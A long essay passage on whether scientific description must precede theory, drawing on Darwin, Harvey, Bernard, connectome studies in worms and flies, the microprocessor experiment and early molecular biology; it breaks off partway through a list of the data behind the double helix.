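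For each protein, Penny and his colleagues wanted the tree that required the fewest changes. Their computers could not try all 34 million possible trees, so they devised a method that built trees one species at a time and abandoned any that already required more changes than the best complete tree so far. Cutting an inner branch of a tree divides the species into two sets. To measure how much two trees differ, they counted the divisions found in one tree but not the other. A fully branched tree of 11 species has eight inner branches, so this distance runs from 0, for identical trees, to 16.

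Rodrigo (2009), a biologist who built on this work, explains that they calculated the distances to expect between pairs of random trees and found that the trees from the five proteins were far too similar for chance to be a likely explanation. But he doubts that they tested evolution as a whole. If the trees had disagreed, he says, biologists would have looked for another evolutionary explanation, such as the exchange of genes between species, rather than give up evolution. He thinks such tests work best against a well-defined rival hypothesis. In 1989, for example, Penny and others tested a proposal that influenza viruses repeatedly arrive from space. If that were true, there would be no reason to expect the viruses in successive epidemics to be close relatives, but they were.

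Rodrigo's objection is fair, though it applies to the word "evolution" more than to common descent. If the protein trees had disagreed completely, that would have been a serious problem for the view that these 11 species had one branching history. The test also bears on whether evolutionary theory needed Linnaean classification, because it used no ranks, museum anatomy or judgements of affinity. Biologists with no tradition of classification could in principle have found the pattern from protein sequences, but they would still have needed a collection of sequences and someone to suggest that comparing trees was worthwhile.

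### What the collections did not supply

Darwin drew the idea of natural selection mostly from sources other than Linnaean classification. He took from the geologist Charles Lyell the idea that small causes can have large effects over very long periods. He got the struggle for existence from Malthus, and learned from pigeon breeders how much people can change a species by choosing which animals to breed. None of the premises of natural selection refers to genera or orders, and a farmer who knows only sheep could observe them all in one flock.

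In a letter to Lyell in October 1859, Darwin used classification and plant catalogues to support different arguments. He wrote that classification, embryology and the comparison of body parts show that all vertebrates descended from one parent. He used the catalogues to answer a possible defence of creation, Lyell's suggestion that a creator might have given Galápagos species an American character so that they could compete with American forms. Darwin replied that European plants, which had no close relatives among the native ones, had overrun large areas around the River Plate. Alphonse de Candolle's results also showed that plants which establish themselves in a new country usually belong to genera not native to it.

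Most naturalists accepted common descent within about fifteen years of the *Origin*, but biologists did not generally accept natural selection until they had learned from breeding experiments how inheritance works. A better catalogue of species would have done little to speed that acceptance.

### Lamarck, Wallace and two outsiders

Darwin's history alone can't show how much the catalogue mattered, but other people worked on the same problem with different resources. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had published a flora of France and had charge of the invertebrates at the natural history museum in Paris, so he had one of the best collections in the world. By 1800 he was teaching that species change. Lyell credited him with the idea of a genealogical link between the earliest forms and the present ones. But Lamarck thought that simple organisms kept arising from non-living matter and becoming more complex,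 so his theory did not trace all living things to a few common ancestors. Darwin told Lyell that he had got "not a fact or idea" from Lamarck's book. Cuvier worked at the same museum with comparable material and rejected evolution altogether, so the specimens evidently did not determine either man's theory.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who earned his living by collecting, is a better test because he reached both of Darwin's conclusions independently. *Evolution Flies*, a letter to *Science*, points out that he and Darwin both inferred common descent from the way related forms are distributed among islands and continents. Wallace took a published catalogue of the world's birds with him to the Malay Archipelago. In 1855 he argued that every new species appears near an older one that closely resembles it. In 1858 he arrived at natural selection, also after recalling Malthus.

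Wallace already had evolution in mind when he went to the Amazon to collect. He had read a popular book in favour of it in 1845, and before he left in 1848 he told a friend that he wanted to study one family of animals thoroughly with the origin of species in view. Unlike Darwin, he did not rely on evidence from breeders, and in his 1858 essay he argued that we can learn little about wild varieties from domestic animals. Both men relied on classification, the distribution of species, Lyell and Malthus. Artificial selection helped Darwin but was not needed to find the theory.

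Two others arrived at the idea of natural selection using hardly any natural history. William Charles Wells, a physician in London, suggested in 1813 that human populations differed in skin colour because some people resisted local diseases better than others and left more descendants. In 1831 Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, stated a more general version in the appendix to a book on growing timber for ships. Neither developed the idea much or persuaded many people, and Darwin learned of both only after publishing his own theory.

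Description therefore came before the theory of common descent, although naturalists continued their descriptive work after theorising began. Darwin relied on a catalogue that was already large in 1837, but he did his own most thorough cataloguing when he had a theory to guide him. Description also came before the theory of natural selection, in the sense that Linnaeus came before Malthus, but this tells us little about how anyone arrived at the theory.

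There is strong evidence that descriptive natural history enabled the theory of common descent. Gould could not have recognised the Galápagos birds as new species without earlier descriptions, and Darwin's argument from groups within groups depended on a century of other people's work. The names, the museum specimens and the natural classification all helped him. Linnaeus's sexual system of plants, which Linnaeus himself considered artificial, contributed much less. Classification helped only indirectly with the theory of natural selection, mainly by leading Darwin and Wallace to ask how species change.

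Wells and Matthew are good evidence against the necessity claim for natural selection, even if their versions were too brief to count as adequate theories. Common descent is a harder case. Nobody argued for it convincingly before naturalists had described and compared a great many species, and it is difficult to imagine how anyone could have done so without that work in 1800 or 1850. The protein trees suggest another route, but nobody could have taken it before the second half of the twentieth century. At most, the history supports the claim that a large body of comparisons was needed at the time, though it did not have to be complete or come from Linnaeus.

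## Did physiology follow from anatomy?

Anatomists had described the human body in great detail before William Harvey explained how blood moves through it. In 1543 Andreas Vesalius, who taught at Padua, published a large illustrated anatomy based on his own dissections. In 1603 Girolamo Fabricius, a later professor at Padua, published a description of the valves in the veins. His former student Harvey argued in *De Motu Cordis* (1628) that the heart pumps blood out through the arteries and that the same blood returns through the veins. This sequence fits the view that description comes before theory.

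But physiology is much older than Vesalius. Galen, a Greek physician who worked in Rome in the second century, tied off the ureters of living animals to show that urine comes from the kidneys. He also thought that the liver makes blood from food and that the veins carry it to the rest of the body, which uses it up as nourishment. He believed that a little of it seeps through tiny pores in the septum, the wall between the two sides of the heart, and mixes with air from the lungs before entering the arteries. On this theory, most blood travels only one way, so the liver has to keep making more.

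Galen had mostly dissected apes, pigs and other animals, and Vesalius found many places where his descriptions did not fit a human body. Galen had said, for example, that the lower jaw consists of two bones, but in human adults it is one. Vesalius also could not find the pores in the septum. In 1543 he marvelled that God could make blood sweat through passages too small to see, but in his second edition, in 1555, he openly doubted whether any blood got through. His better anatomy gave him evidence against part of Galen's theory, but it did not lead him to a new one.

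Others rejected the pores based on less anatomical work or different evidence. Ibn al-Nafis, a physician in Cairo, argued in 1242 that the septum is solid and that blood must reach the left side of the heart through the lungs. Realdo Colombo, who had worked with Vesalius, published the same conclusion in 1559 and supported it with experiments on living animals. Neither concluded that blood circulates around the whole body.

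### Harvey's calculation

Harvey complained that anatomists studied only dead human beings. He examined living animals of nearly eighty species, according to Stanford University's *William Harvey (1578-1657)*. The hearts of cold-blooded animals were especially useful because they beat slowly enough to follow. When he pinched the main vein leading to a snake's heart, the heart turned pale and shrank. When he pinched the artery leading out of it, the heart swelled and turned purple. Blood evidently entered by the vein and left by the artery.

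He then asked how much blood leaves the heart. He had found that the left ventricle of a corpse could hold more than two ounces, but he did not assume that the heart empties itself at every beat. For the sake of argument, he supposed that it might expel as little as one drachm, an eighth of an ounce. He also supposed that it beats only 1,000 times in half an hour, although he knew that some people's hearts beat two, three or even four times as often. The total is then

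1/8 ounce × 1,000 = 125 ounces,

or nearly four kilograms in half an hour. Nobody eats and drinks at anything like that rate, so the liver could not be making the blood from food. Nor could the body use it up so quickly. Unless the blood somehow got back from the arteries to the veins, the veins would run dry and the arteries would burst.

Popular accounts often give Harvey a higher estimate than his own. In Stanford's version, he multiplied two ounces by 72 beats a minute and got 8,640 ounces an hour. His own low estimate makes a better argument because a critic could not dismiss it as exaggerated. It was far too low. A resting adult's heart pumps about five litres a minute, or 150 litres in half an hour, roughly forty times Harvey's figure. But he needed only to show that the heart pumps more blood than food could supply, and even his low estimate showed that.

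Harvey checked the reasoning on sheep. If a sheep's heart expels one scruple (a twenty-fourth of an ounce) at each beat, then 1,000 beats move about three and a half pounds of blood, and he had found that a whole sheep contains no more than four pounds. To the objection that a cow can turn its food into several gallons of milk a day, he replied that the heart moves as much in an hour or two.

### Bandages and valves

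The calculation implied that blood must return to the heart, but did not show the route. To find it, Harvey tied a bandage around a man's upper arm. When he tied it very tightly, the pulse at the wrist disappeared, and the artery throbbed and swelled above the bandage. The hand kept its colour and slowly grew colder. Harvey then loosened the bandage to the tightness surgeons used for blood-letting. The hand immediately filled with blood, and the veins swelled below the bandage but not above it.

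Arteries lie deeper than most veins, so a moderately tight bandage squeezes the veins shut and leaves the arteries open. Blood can then enter the hand but not leave. It must therefore come in through the arteries and go out through the veins, passing from one to the other somewhere in the hand.

Fabricius thought that the valves in the veins slow the blood to keep it from sinking into the hands and feet. Harvey pointed out that the valves in the neck face downwards, so they would do nothing to stop blood from falling. All the valves he examined faced the heart. He could easily push a probe through a vein towards the heart, but the valves blocked it in the other direction. In a similar test on a living arm, he pressed a vein shut with one finger and used another to stroke the blood upwards past the next valve. The emptied stretch stayed empty until he lifted the first finger, and then it filled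 from below.

Each part of the argument combined anatomy with something else:

| What Harvey argued | What dissection contributed | What measurement or intervention contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The heart drives blood out and the blood cannot flow back | The valves of the heart | Watching living hearts and pinching the vessels of a snake |
| Blood passes through the lungs | The solid septum, and the hearts of fish and of unborn mammals | Little that was new |
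| Food cannot replace what the heart pumps | The capacity of the ventricle | The number of beats and the amount of blood in a sheep |
| Blood enters a limb by the arteries and leaves by the veins | The positions of the vessels | Tight and looser bandages |
| Blood in the veins moves only towards the heart | The valves that Fabricius described | The probe, and emptying a vein with a finger |

It is not clear which of these gave Harvey the idea. The chemist Robert Boyle recalled Harvey telling him it was the arrangement of the valves in the veins. In his book, Harvey wrote that he had long thought about the quantity of blood, the valves and the size of the vessels before he began to wonder whether the blood might move in a circle. He thought nature would not have made the vessels so large for no reason. The Blood Project's *William Harvey on the Blood* points out that he inherited this principle,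 that nature does nothing in vain, from Aristotle and Galen. So Harvey overthrew part of an old theory with anatomy he had interpreted using another part of it.

Harvey never saw how blood gets from the arteries to the veins. He could say only that there must be either direct junctions or pores in the flesh. In 1661, four years after Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi looked at a frog's lung through a microscope and described the capillaries. On this point the theory came before the description, so anatomists knew what to look for.

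### Sugar in the liver

Claude Bernard, who made many of the main discoveries in nineteenth-century physiology, argued in his lectures in the 1850s that nobody can deduce an organ's function from its structure alone. He rejected the view of Albrecht von Haller, a leading physiologist of the eighteenth century, who had called physiology "animated anatomy". In his view, anatomists who seem to deduce a function are relying on something they already know. They recognise the bladder as a reservoir because it resembles containers that people make. Harvey, whose use of the valves in the veins might seem to be such a deduction, himself compared them to the floodgates of a river. Anatomists had also examined the spleen and the thyroid carefully, but these organs resemble no familiar device, and anatomists had not been able to work out their functions from their structure.

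Bernard's best example was the liver. Anatomists knew its shape, its blood vessels and the duct through which it releases bile, and physicians generally thought its function was to make bile. Most chemists believed that only plants could make sugar and that animals could only break it down. In 1848 Bernard fed a dog only meat, which contains almost no sugar, yet he found plenty of sugar in the blood leaving its liver.

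At first Bernard also found sugar in the portal vein, which carries blood from the intestines to the liver. He suspected that blood had leaked backwards out of the liver when he opened the animal. When he tied off the portal vein before taking his sample, the sugar on the intestinal side disappeared. In 1855 he removed a liver, ran water through its vessels until no more sugar washed out, and left it for a day. The liver then contained sugar again, so it must have been making sugar from something stored in its own tissue. Two years later he isolated this substance, glycogen.

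Georges Cuvier had given the anatomists' side of the argument in 1800. He objected that the parts of an animal work only together, so an experimenter who removes one destroys the thing he wants to understand. He thought comparative anatomy was a better method, because nature has already done the experiments. Some species lack an organ that others have, and an anatomist can see what else differs between them.

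Cuvier's warning about damage was reasonable, and Bernard's misleading first sample from the portal vein illustrates the problem. But comparing species would probably not have revealed the sugar. A liver that releases sugar looks much like one that does not, and in every species Cuvier could have compared, the liver has the same general function and the same sort of tissue.

A stronger reply is that Bernard's experiment depended on anatomists having already traced the vessels. To compare the blood before and after it passed through the liver, he had to know which vein enters the liver from the intestines and which veins leave it for the heart. He knew from anatomy where to take his samples, but not that he should test them for sugar. His widest survey, which looked for sugar in the livers of birds, reptiles, fish and molluscs, came after the discovery.

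### The wiring of a worm

Neuroscientists can now test Bernard's view on a much larger scale. A connectome maps the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they signal to each other. It is an anatomical catalogue, and a good example of Strasser's claim that collecting remained central to the experimental sciences. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the first connectome, for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers spent a decade tracing the neurons with felt-tip pens on printed electron microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey 2026, *Connectomes*).

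The map soon helped to explain a simple behaviour. A worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and his colleagues, including White, used the wiring to trace likely paths from the neurons that sense touch to the ones that drive the muscles. They needed the map to choose which neurons to kill with a laser, and they tested their choices by watching which response the worm lost.

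Neuroscientists have had much less success with the worm's behaviour in general. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want interpretability researchers to learn from neuroscience, cite the worm as proof that a full list of neurons and connections is not enough. The original map also had gaps. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* added missing connections in 2011. It describes knowing the wiring as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, but possibly not sufficient.

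Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how far the worm's wiring falls short of predicting how signals travel between its neurons. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 living worms and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and detected a signal in 1,310 of them using a strict statistical standard.

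They also simulated the same experiment using the connectome. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to one another, as expected, and the pairs with the largest predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But overall, R², the usual measure of agreement, was below 0, which means the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time.

One possible reason is that an electron microscope does not show how strong a synapse is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Randi and colleagues therefore let a computer choose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but remained poor. It was also somewhat better in mutant worms that cannot release certain chemical signals in the normal way. In ordinary worms these signals drift between neurons that share no synapse,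 sometimes acting in less than a second, so even a perfect map of the synapses would leave them out.

The worms were immobilised and less active than normal ones, so some of the mismatch may come from the experiment. Models of small parts of the nervous system have done better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, covers a core group of neurons that control crawling. In the simulation, the neurons for moving forwards settled at a higher level than those for reversing, a bias that other researchers had found. But the modellers used data about activity as well as wiring.

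### Predicting what a fly's neurons do

In 2024 a large collaboration published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Neuroscientists have since mapped the nervous system of a male. They had theories about some of what the fly's brain does before they had these maps. In 1956, for instance, Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a model of how insects detect motion, decades before anyone could trace the neurons responsible.

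The most impressive predictions concern this same ability. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a simulation of 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They took the wiring from several earlier maps of the part of the brain that processes vision. For two connected neurons, they set the strength of the connection to

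w = s × a × n,

where n is the number of synapses in the map, a is the strength of a single synapse, and s is +1 or −1 depending on whether the connection excites or inhibits. They did not know a, but assumed it was the same for every pair of neurons of the same two types. They also did not know how quickly each type of neuron responds or how active it is at rest. This left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million.

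To find these numbers, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the simulation to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from real neurons. They repeated the training to get 50 versions and compared the results with recordings from 26 studies by other people. Some neurons in a fly's visual system respond mainly when a light gets brighter, others when it gets darker. Biologists had established the preference of 32 types, and the median prediction of the 50 versions was right for all of them. The best version got 30 right. The simulations also identified T4 and T5, the two groups of neurons known to respond to the direction of movement.

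Lappalainen and colleagues gave the network a function as well as a structure by training it to detect motion, so these results contradict Bernard less than they seem to. When they kept the full wiring but chose the 734 numbers at random, they could still predict which neurons prefer light or dark, but not which directions the motion detectors prefer. When they trained the network but gave it only a rough list of which cell types connect to which, the predictions were also poor. They needed both the catalogue and an idea of what the circuit was for.

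Sometimes a person can get that idea from the wiring. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, studied three types of neuron called Dm3, whose function nobody knew. From their connections he predicted that each type responds to lines at a particular angle, and that together they help the fly to see shapes. As Kyllmann and Keesey report, later recordings from living flies confirmed the prediction. Seung needed all three types, but an earlier classification had recognised only two. Researchers had found the third by sorting neurons according to their connections. This is a very clear case of a catalogue leading to an explanation. It also fits Bernard's account of how anatomists reason, since neuroscientists had known for decades that cats and monkeys have neurons which respond to lines at particular angles.

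In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain, adjusting only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, water and bitter substances, then tested the predicted effects by imaging, silencing and activating neurons in real flies.

### How much the wiring leaves open

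Recent research has made the limits of these predictions clearer. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in 2025 that networks with identical wiring can often behave differently, but that recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can show how the real network behaves. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes an extreme example: a network with the fly's connections, each of adjustable strength, that could learn to add two-digit numbers. Flies do not do arithmetic, so the pattern of connections evidently does not determine what a network does.

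In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested the 50 trained versions of the vision model and found that they often work differently. Silencing the output of T4 and T5 almost completely stopped 40 of them from detecting motion in the test clips but impaired the other ten less. The model also failed a new test. Real flies turn in response to a certain stationary pattern of light and dark gradients, as if it were moving. Dhawan predicted in advance that at least 35 of the 50 versions would detect motion in the direction in which flies turn, and that this direction would reverse when the pattern was flipped. For each orientation of the pattern, only three versions responded strongly enough in the right direction, and no version did so for both.

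Researchers often try to show that the wiring matters by comparing a model that has the real connections with one whose connections they have shuffled. Yeyuan Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, shows how misleading this can be. In a model of the part of the brain where flies learn smells, one version of the real wiring's advantage went as follows:

- When Liu chose the unmeasured quantities to suit the real wiring, it remembered smells more accurately than the shuffled wiring, by 9 percentage points.
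- When Liu chose them separately for each wiring, the real one still won by 9 points.
- When Liu allowed only values that agree with recordings from flies, the real wiring lost by 9 points.

The result depended on what share of the active neurons belong to one subtype. Imaging suggests about 44 per cent, but at that share the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Flies can learn, so the model must lack something important. Other conclusions held in every version of the comparison, including the benefit of having separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment. A connectome can therefore support a claim about function, but only if the claim does not depend on particular assumptions about what the anatomists could not measure.

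### The microprocessor

In all these cases, neuroscientists do not know the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood. It was used in early home computers and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed its circuits and traced every connection between its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. As Jonas said in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

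Jonas and Kording simulated the chip while it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three kinds of behaviour. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience. First they disabled each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might damage part of a brain. In 1,565 cases this had no effect, and in 1,560 none of the games would start. The other 385 transistors affected one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that any program might need, so it would be wrong to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because disabling it affects only that game.

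Their other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of brightness on the screen, as neurons in the eye might, although they had no direct role in setting the brightness. A program that sorted transistors by their connections produced several types, although the chip physically has only one. A method for finding patterns in the activity of all the transistors did detect the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording recognised these only because they knew what to look for. None of the results resembled the explanation engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

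One objection to the study comes from SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), which argues that because the chip is a general-purpose computer, it would have been more sensible to test how damage affects its computing in general than whether it can run particular games. Jonas and Kording partly agree. They say disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, but that neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in a brain either.

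Another objection is that a designed machine may be a poor model of anything that evolved or learned. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that researchers who test their methods on tidy, familiar examples may develop methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expect. This is a good reason not to trust a method merely because it works on a chip, but it is less helpful as a defence of methods that fail on one.

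Kyllmann and Keesey draw the opposite lesson from the comparison, saying that nobody could make real progress in reverse-engineering a microprocessor without a wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording also call the diagram the crucial first step, since they could not have simulated the chip without it. But their simulation reproduced the chip's behavior in full and still did not explain it. Krakauer and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, use the study to ask whether researchers should expect to discover a process by examining the machinery that carries it out.

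Jonas and Kording suggest that someone who already understood how to write numbers in binary might have done better by looking for a circuit that adds them. This person would use the wiring diagram to test a theory about one small part of the chip, much as Harvey used the valves.

### How much anatomy did physiology need?

The claim that anatomical description came before physiological theory is mostly true for the circulation of the blood. Anatomists had described the heart, the main vessels and the valves before Harvey explained them, although they described the capillaries only afterwards. The claim is false for physiology as a whole, because Galen had done experiments and formed a theory some 1,300 years before Vesalius published his atlas.

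The claim that anatomy enabled physiology is well supported. Harvey relied on anatomy at every step, Bernard could not have located the source of the sugar without knowing the vessels, and Seung found a function for the Dm3 neurons by examining their connections. But each of them used only a small part of the known anatomy to answer a specific question. Attempts to explain a whole system from a complete map of it have been much less successful.

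The claim that physiologists needed a general cataloguing stage has little support. Harvey did need to know some anatomy, and it is hard to see how anyone could have discovered the circulation without knowing that the heart has valves, but Galen had already known that. For centuries, surgeons had tied bandages above the cut when they let blood, and anyone who wondered why the veins swell on the side away from the heart could have begun Harvey's experiment. Fabricius knew more about the valves in the veins than anyone else alive, and he still thought that blood in the veins flowed away from the heart.

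## Did physicists found molecular biology without a catalogue?

Max Delbrück came to biology with the opposite handicap to Fabricius. He was a theoretical physicist who knew very little about living things when he heard Niels Bohr suggest in a 1932 lecture that biologists might never be able to explain life atom by atom. Delbrück hoped that studying heredity would lead to new laws of physics.

In 1937 Delbrück moved to the California Institute of Technology, where geneticists were working on fruit flies. They had been collecting, naming and mapping mutant flies since 1910. He later recalled that he couldn't understand their papers, because the list of genes for each fly seemed to be a mile long. He found it much easier to work with bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which the biochemist Emory Ellis was studying there. About half an hour after a phage infects a bacterium,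 the bacterium bursts and releases dozens of new phages. An experimenter can count them by spreading them over a dish of bacteria, where each one leaves a clear spot. Delbrück hoped phages would be for biologists what the hydrogen atom had been for physicists, a case simple enough to understand completely.

In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, so that each laboratory could use the others' results. A naturalist might instead have collected and compared as many phages as possible. The researchers around Delbrück became known as the phage group, and one of its younger members, James Watson, proposed the double helix with Francis Crick in 1953. If physicists and their students found out how genes work by studying a few viruses and reasoning from physical principles, it is hard to maintain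 that a science has to catalogue before it can explain.

### Why a gene must be a molecule

Erwin Schrödinger made the most famous argument of this kind in *What Is Life?* (1944). He began by noting that many physical laws hold only because they describe averages over enormous numbers of atoms. With n atoms, random fluctuations typically amount to about 1/√n of the total, which is negligible for a balloon full of gas but about 3 per cent for 1,000 atoms. Experiments on fruit flies suggested that a gene might contain no more than 1,000 atoms. Yet members of the Habsburg family had inherited the same protruding lower lip for centuries, so a gene could evidently keep its structure at body temperature for that long.

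Schrödinger's explanation was that a gene is a molecule. Quantum mechanics allows a molecule only certain stable arrangements of its atoms, and to get from one to another it needs some minimum amount of energy, W. Random heat motion occasionally supplies this energy. The average wait is about

t = τe^(W/kT),

where T is the temperature, k is a constant of nature, and τ is roughly the time the atoms take to vibrate once, perhaps 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. If W is 30 times kT, the molecule lasts for a tenth of a second. If W is 50 times kT, it lasts for about 16 months, and at 60 times for about 30,000 years. A very small structure can therefore be extremely stable. When it does change it changes in one jump, as genes do when they mutate.

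He also argued that a gene had to be an "aperiodic" solid, with units that vary along its length, because an ordinary crystal repeats the same pattern and so has no room for instructions. A few kinds of unit would be enough. In Morse code, for example, dots and dashes in groups of up to four give 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 different signs.

This reasoning was impressive, but it did not start from physics alone. In the chapter *Delbruck's Model Discussed and Tested*, Schrödinger took his general picture of the gene from a model that Delbrück had published in 1935 with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the biophysicist Karl Zimmer. Timoféeff-Ressovsky had exposed fruit flies to X-rays and found that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, which suggested that a single hit could cause a mutation. He could recognise new mutations only because other geneticists had described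 earlier ones and bred stocks in which new ones would show up. Delbrück therefore depended on the catalogue of mutant flies, which he gave up trying to read two years later.

Schrödinger also got important things wrong. He thought the genetic material was protein. He put the size of a gene at 1,000 atoms, when a typical bacterial gene contains tens of thousands, although his argument about stability still holds. *What is life?*, a bibliography entry on Schrödinger's book, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner on "Schrödinger's fundamental error", which was to write that chromosomes contain both the plan of the future organism and the means of carrying it out. In fact they contain instructions for making the machinery that carries out the plan, and a cell must already have some of that machinery to read them.

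The crystallographer Max Perutz was harsher, arguing in *Physics and the riddle of life* (1987) that Schrödinger's chief merit was to popularise the 1935 paper, and that what was true in the book was not original. But the book clearly attracted talent. According to *Perspectives*, an article on the Nobel Prize website, Watson, Crick and the physicist Maurice Wilkins all said that Schrödinger's lectures had sparked their interest in the subject. The book could therefore have helped found molecular biology by recruiting people to it, even if it did not supply the theory.

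### Jackpots

Delbrück's work with Salvador Luria, a microbiologist at Indiana University, is better evidence for the physicists. When an experimenter adds phages to a cloudy culture of bacteria, the culture clears within hours as the bacteria die. It often turns cloudy again hours or days later, because a few bacteria have survived and their descendants are resistant to the phage. Bacteriologists had argued about the cause of this resistance since the early 1920s. Félix d'Herelle thought that contact with the phage made the survivors resistant. André Gratia and Macfarlane Burnet thought that a few bacteria had mutated before the phage arrived.

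It was difficult to tell who was right, because the only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the phage. Luria first tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, but his results varied wildly from day to day. Robert Robbins, in his introduction to a reprint of Luria and Delbrück (1943), *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, recounts that Luria was at a faculty dance in February 1943, teasing a colleague for losing money in a slot machine, when the colleague hit the jackpot. Luria realised that the variation he had been trying to eliminate could answer his question.

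If bacteria became resistant through contact with the phage, and each had the same tiny chance of doing so, the survivors would be scattered at random among similar cultures. The number of survivors per culture would follow the Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events and has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equal to its mean.

If resistance instead comes from earlier mutations, a bacterium that mutates just before the phage arrives leaves one resistant cell, while one that mutates ten divisions earlier leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Most cultures will contain few resistant bacteria or none, but an occasional culture will contain a great many, so the variance should be much larger than the mean.

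An example from Robbins shows the difference. Twelve resistant bacteria scattered at random among eight groups might be distributed as 2, 4, 0, 2, 0, 1, 1 and 2. The mean and variance are both 1.5. If the twelve belong to two families that each stay together, the distribution might be 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance is 7.75.

Luria and Delbrück first checked that their counting method did not itself produce large variations. They took ten samples from a single culture and found a mean of 16.7 resistant bacteria and a variance of 15, close to what chance would produce. In their most informative experiment, they grew 87 small cultures separately, starting each with so few bacteria that a resistant one was very unlikely to be among them. They then spread each whole culture on a plate covered with phages. Twenty-nine cultures had no resistant bacteria and 17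 had one each, but four had more than 200. The mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431.

The same experiment let them estimate how often bacteria mutate. If the average number of mutations per culture is m, the Poisson distribution gives the share of cultures with no mutation as

p₀ = e⁻ᵐ, so m = −ln p₀.

Here p₀ was 29/87, or one third, so m = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Each culture ended with about 240 million bacteria. From these figures Luria and Delbruck (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, calculated a rate of about three mutations per billion bacteria in each cycle of division. The method is elegant because it relies on the cultures with no resistant bacteria, which had no mutations, and so avoids having to interpret the jackpots, where 300 resistant bacteria may have come from one early mutation or several later ones.

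The results varied even more than the theory predicted, and a second method, based on the average number of resistant bacteria, gave a mutation rate about five times higher. Luria and Delbrück attributed both discrepancies to an excess of early mutations. But no such adjustment could reconcile a variance of 6,431 with the idea that contact with the phage had caused the resistance.

Luria and Delbrück owed the phenomenon and both explanations of it to earlier bacteriologists, and the idea of mutation to botanists and fruit fly geneticists. Burnet had even picked out unusual-looking colonies before adding any phages and found that they were resistant, and Luria and Delbrück acknowledged that he had come nearest to a proof. But they did not use an organised catalogue of bacterial variants, and it is hard to see how one would have helped. They pointed out that research on bacterial variation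 had made little progress because its measurements seemed impossible to reproduce. Without the theory, further measurements would have seemed just as hard to reproduce.

### What went into the double helix

Scientists needed a reason to think that genes are made of DNA before they could ask how its structure explains heredity. One reason came from work on classifying bacteria. In the 1920s Fred Griffith, a medical officer in London, was sorting the bacteria that cause pneumonia into types by their reactions with antibodies. When he injected mice with live harmless bacteria derived from type II and dead virulent bacteria of type III, he could recover live virulent bacteria of type III. Without the classification, he would have had trouble ruling out that the harmless bacteria had merely reverted to their old form. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported that DNA was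 responsible for the change.

The phage group was slower to take DNA seriously. Many of its members began to do so in 1952, when Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a phage injects mostly DNA into a bacterium and leaves most of its protein outside.

Watson and Crick did no experiments on DNA themselves. They built models, and they relied on several kinds of data that other people had produced:

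- Chemists, including Alexander Todd's group in Cambridge, had worked out how sugars and phosphates join to form the backbone of the chain.
- William Astbury's X-ray photographs in the 1930s had shown a spacing of 3.4 ångströms, which he took to be the distance between one base and the next. (The bases are the four chemical units, A, C, G and T, that vary along the chain.)
- Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling had taken much sharper photographs, which indicated a helix that repeats every 34 ångströms, or every ten bases. Franklin's measurements of the crystal's symmetry told Crick that the two chains run in opposite directions. He saw them in a report that Perutz had passed on, and Franklin did not know that he had them.
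- Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist, had found that DNA contains about as much A as T, and about as much G as C.
- Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told them that the textbooks showed some of the bases in the wrong chemical form.

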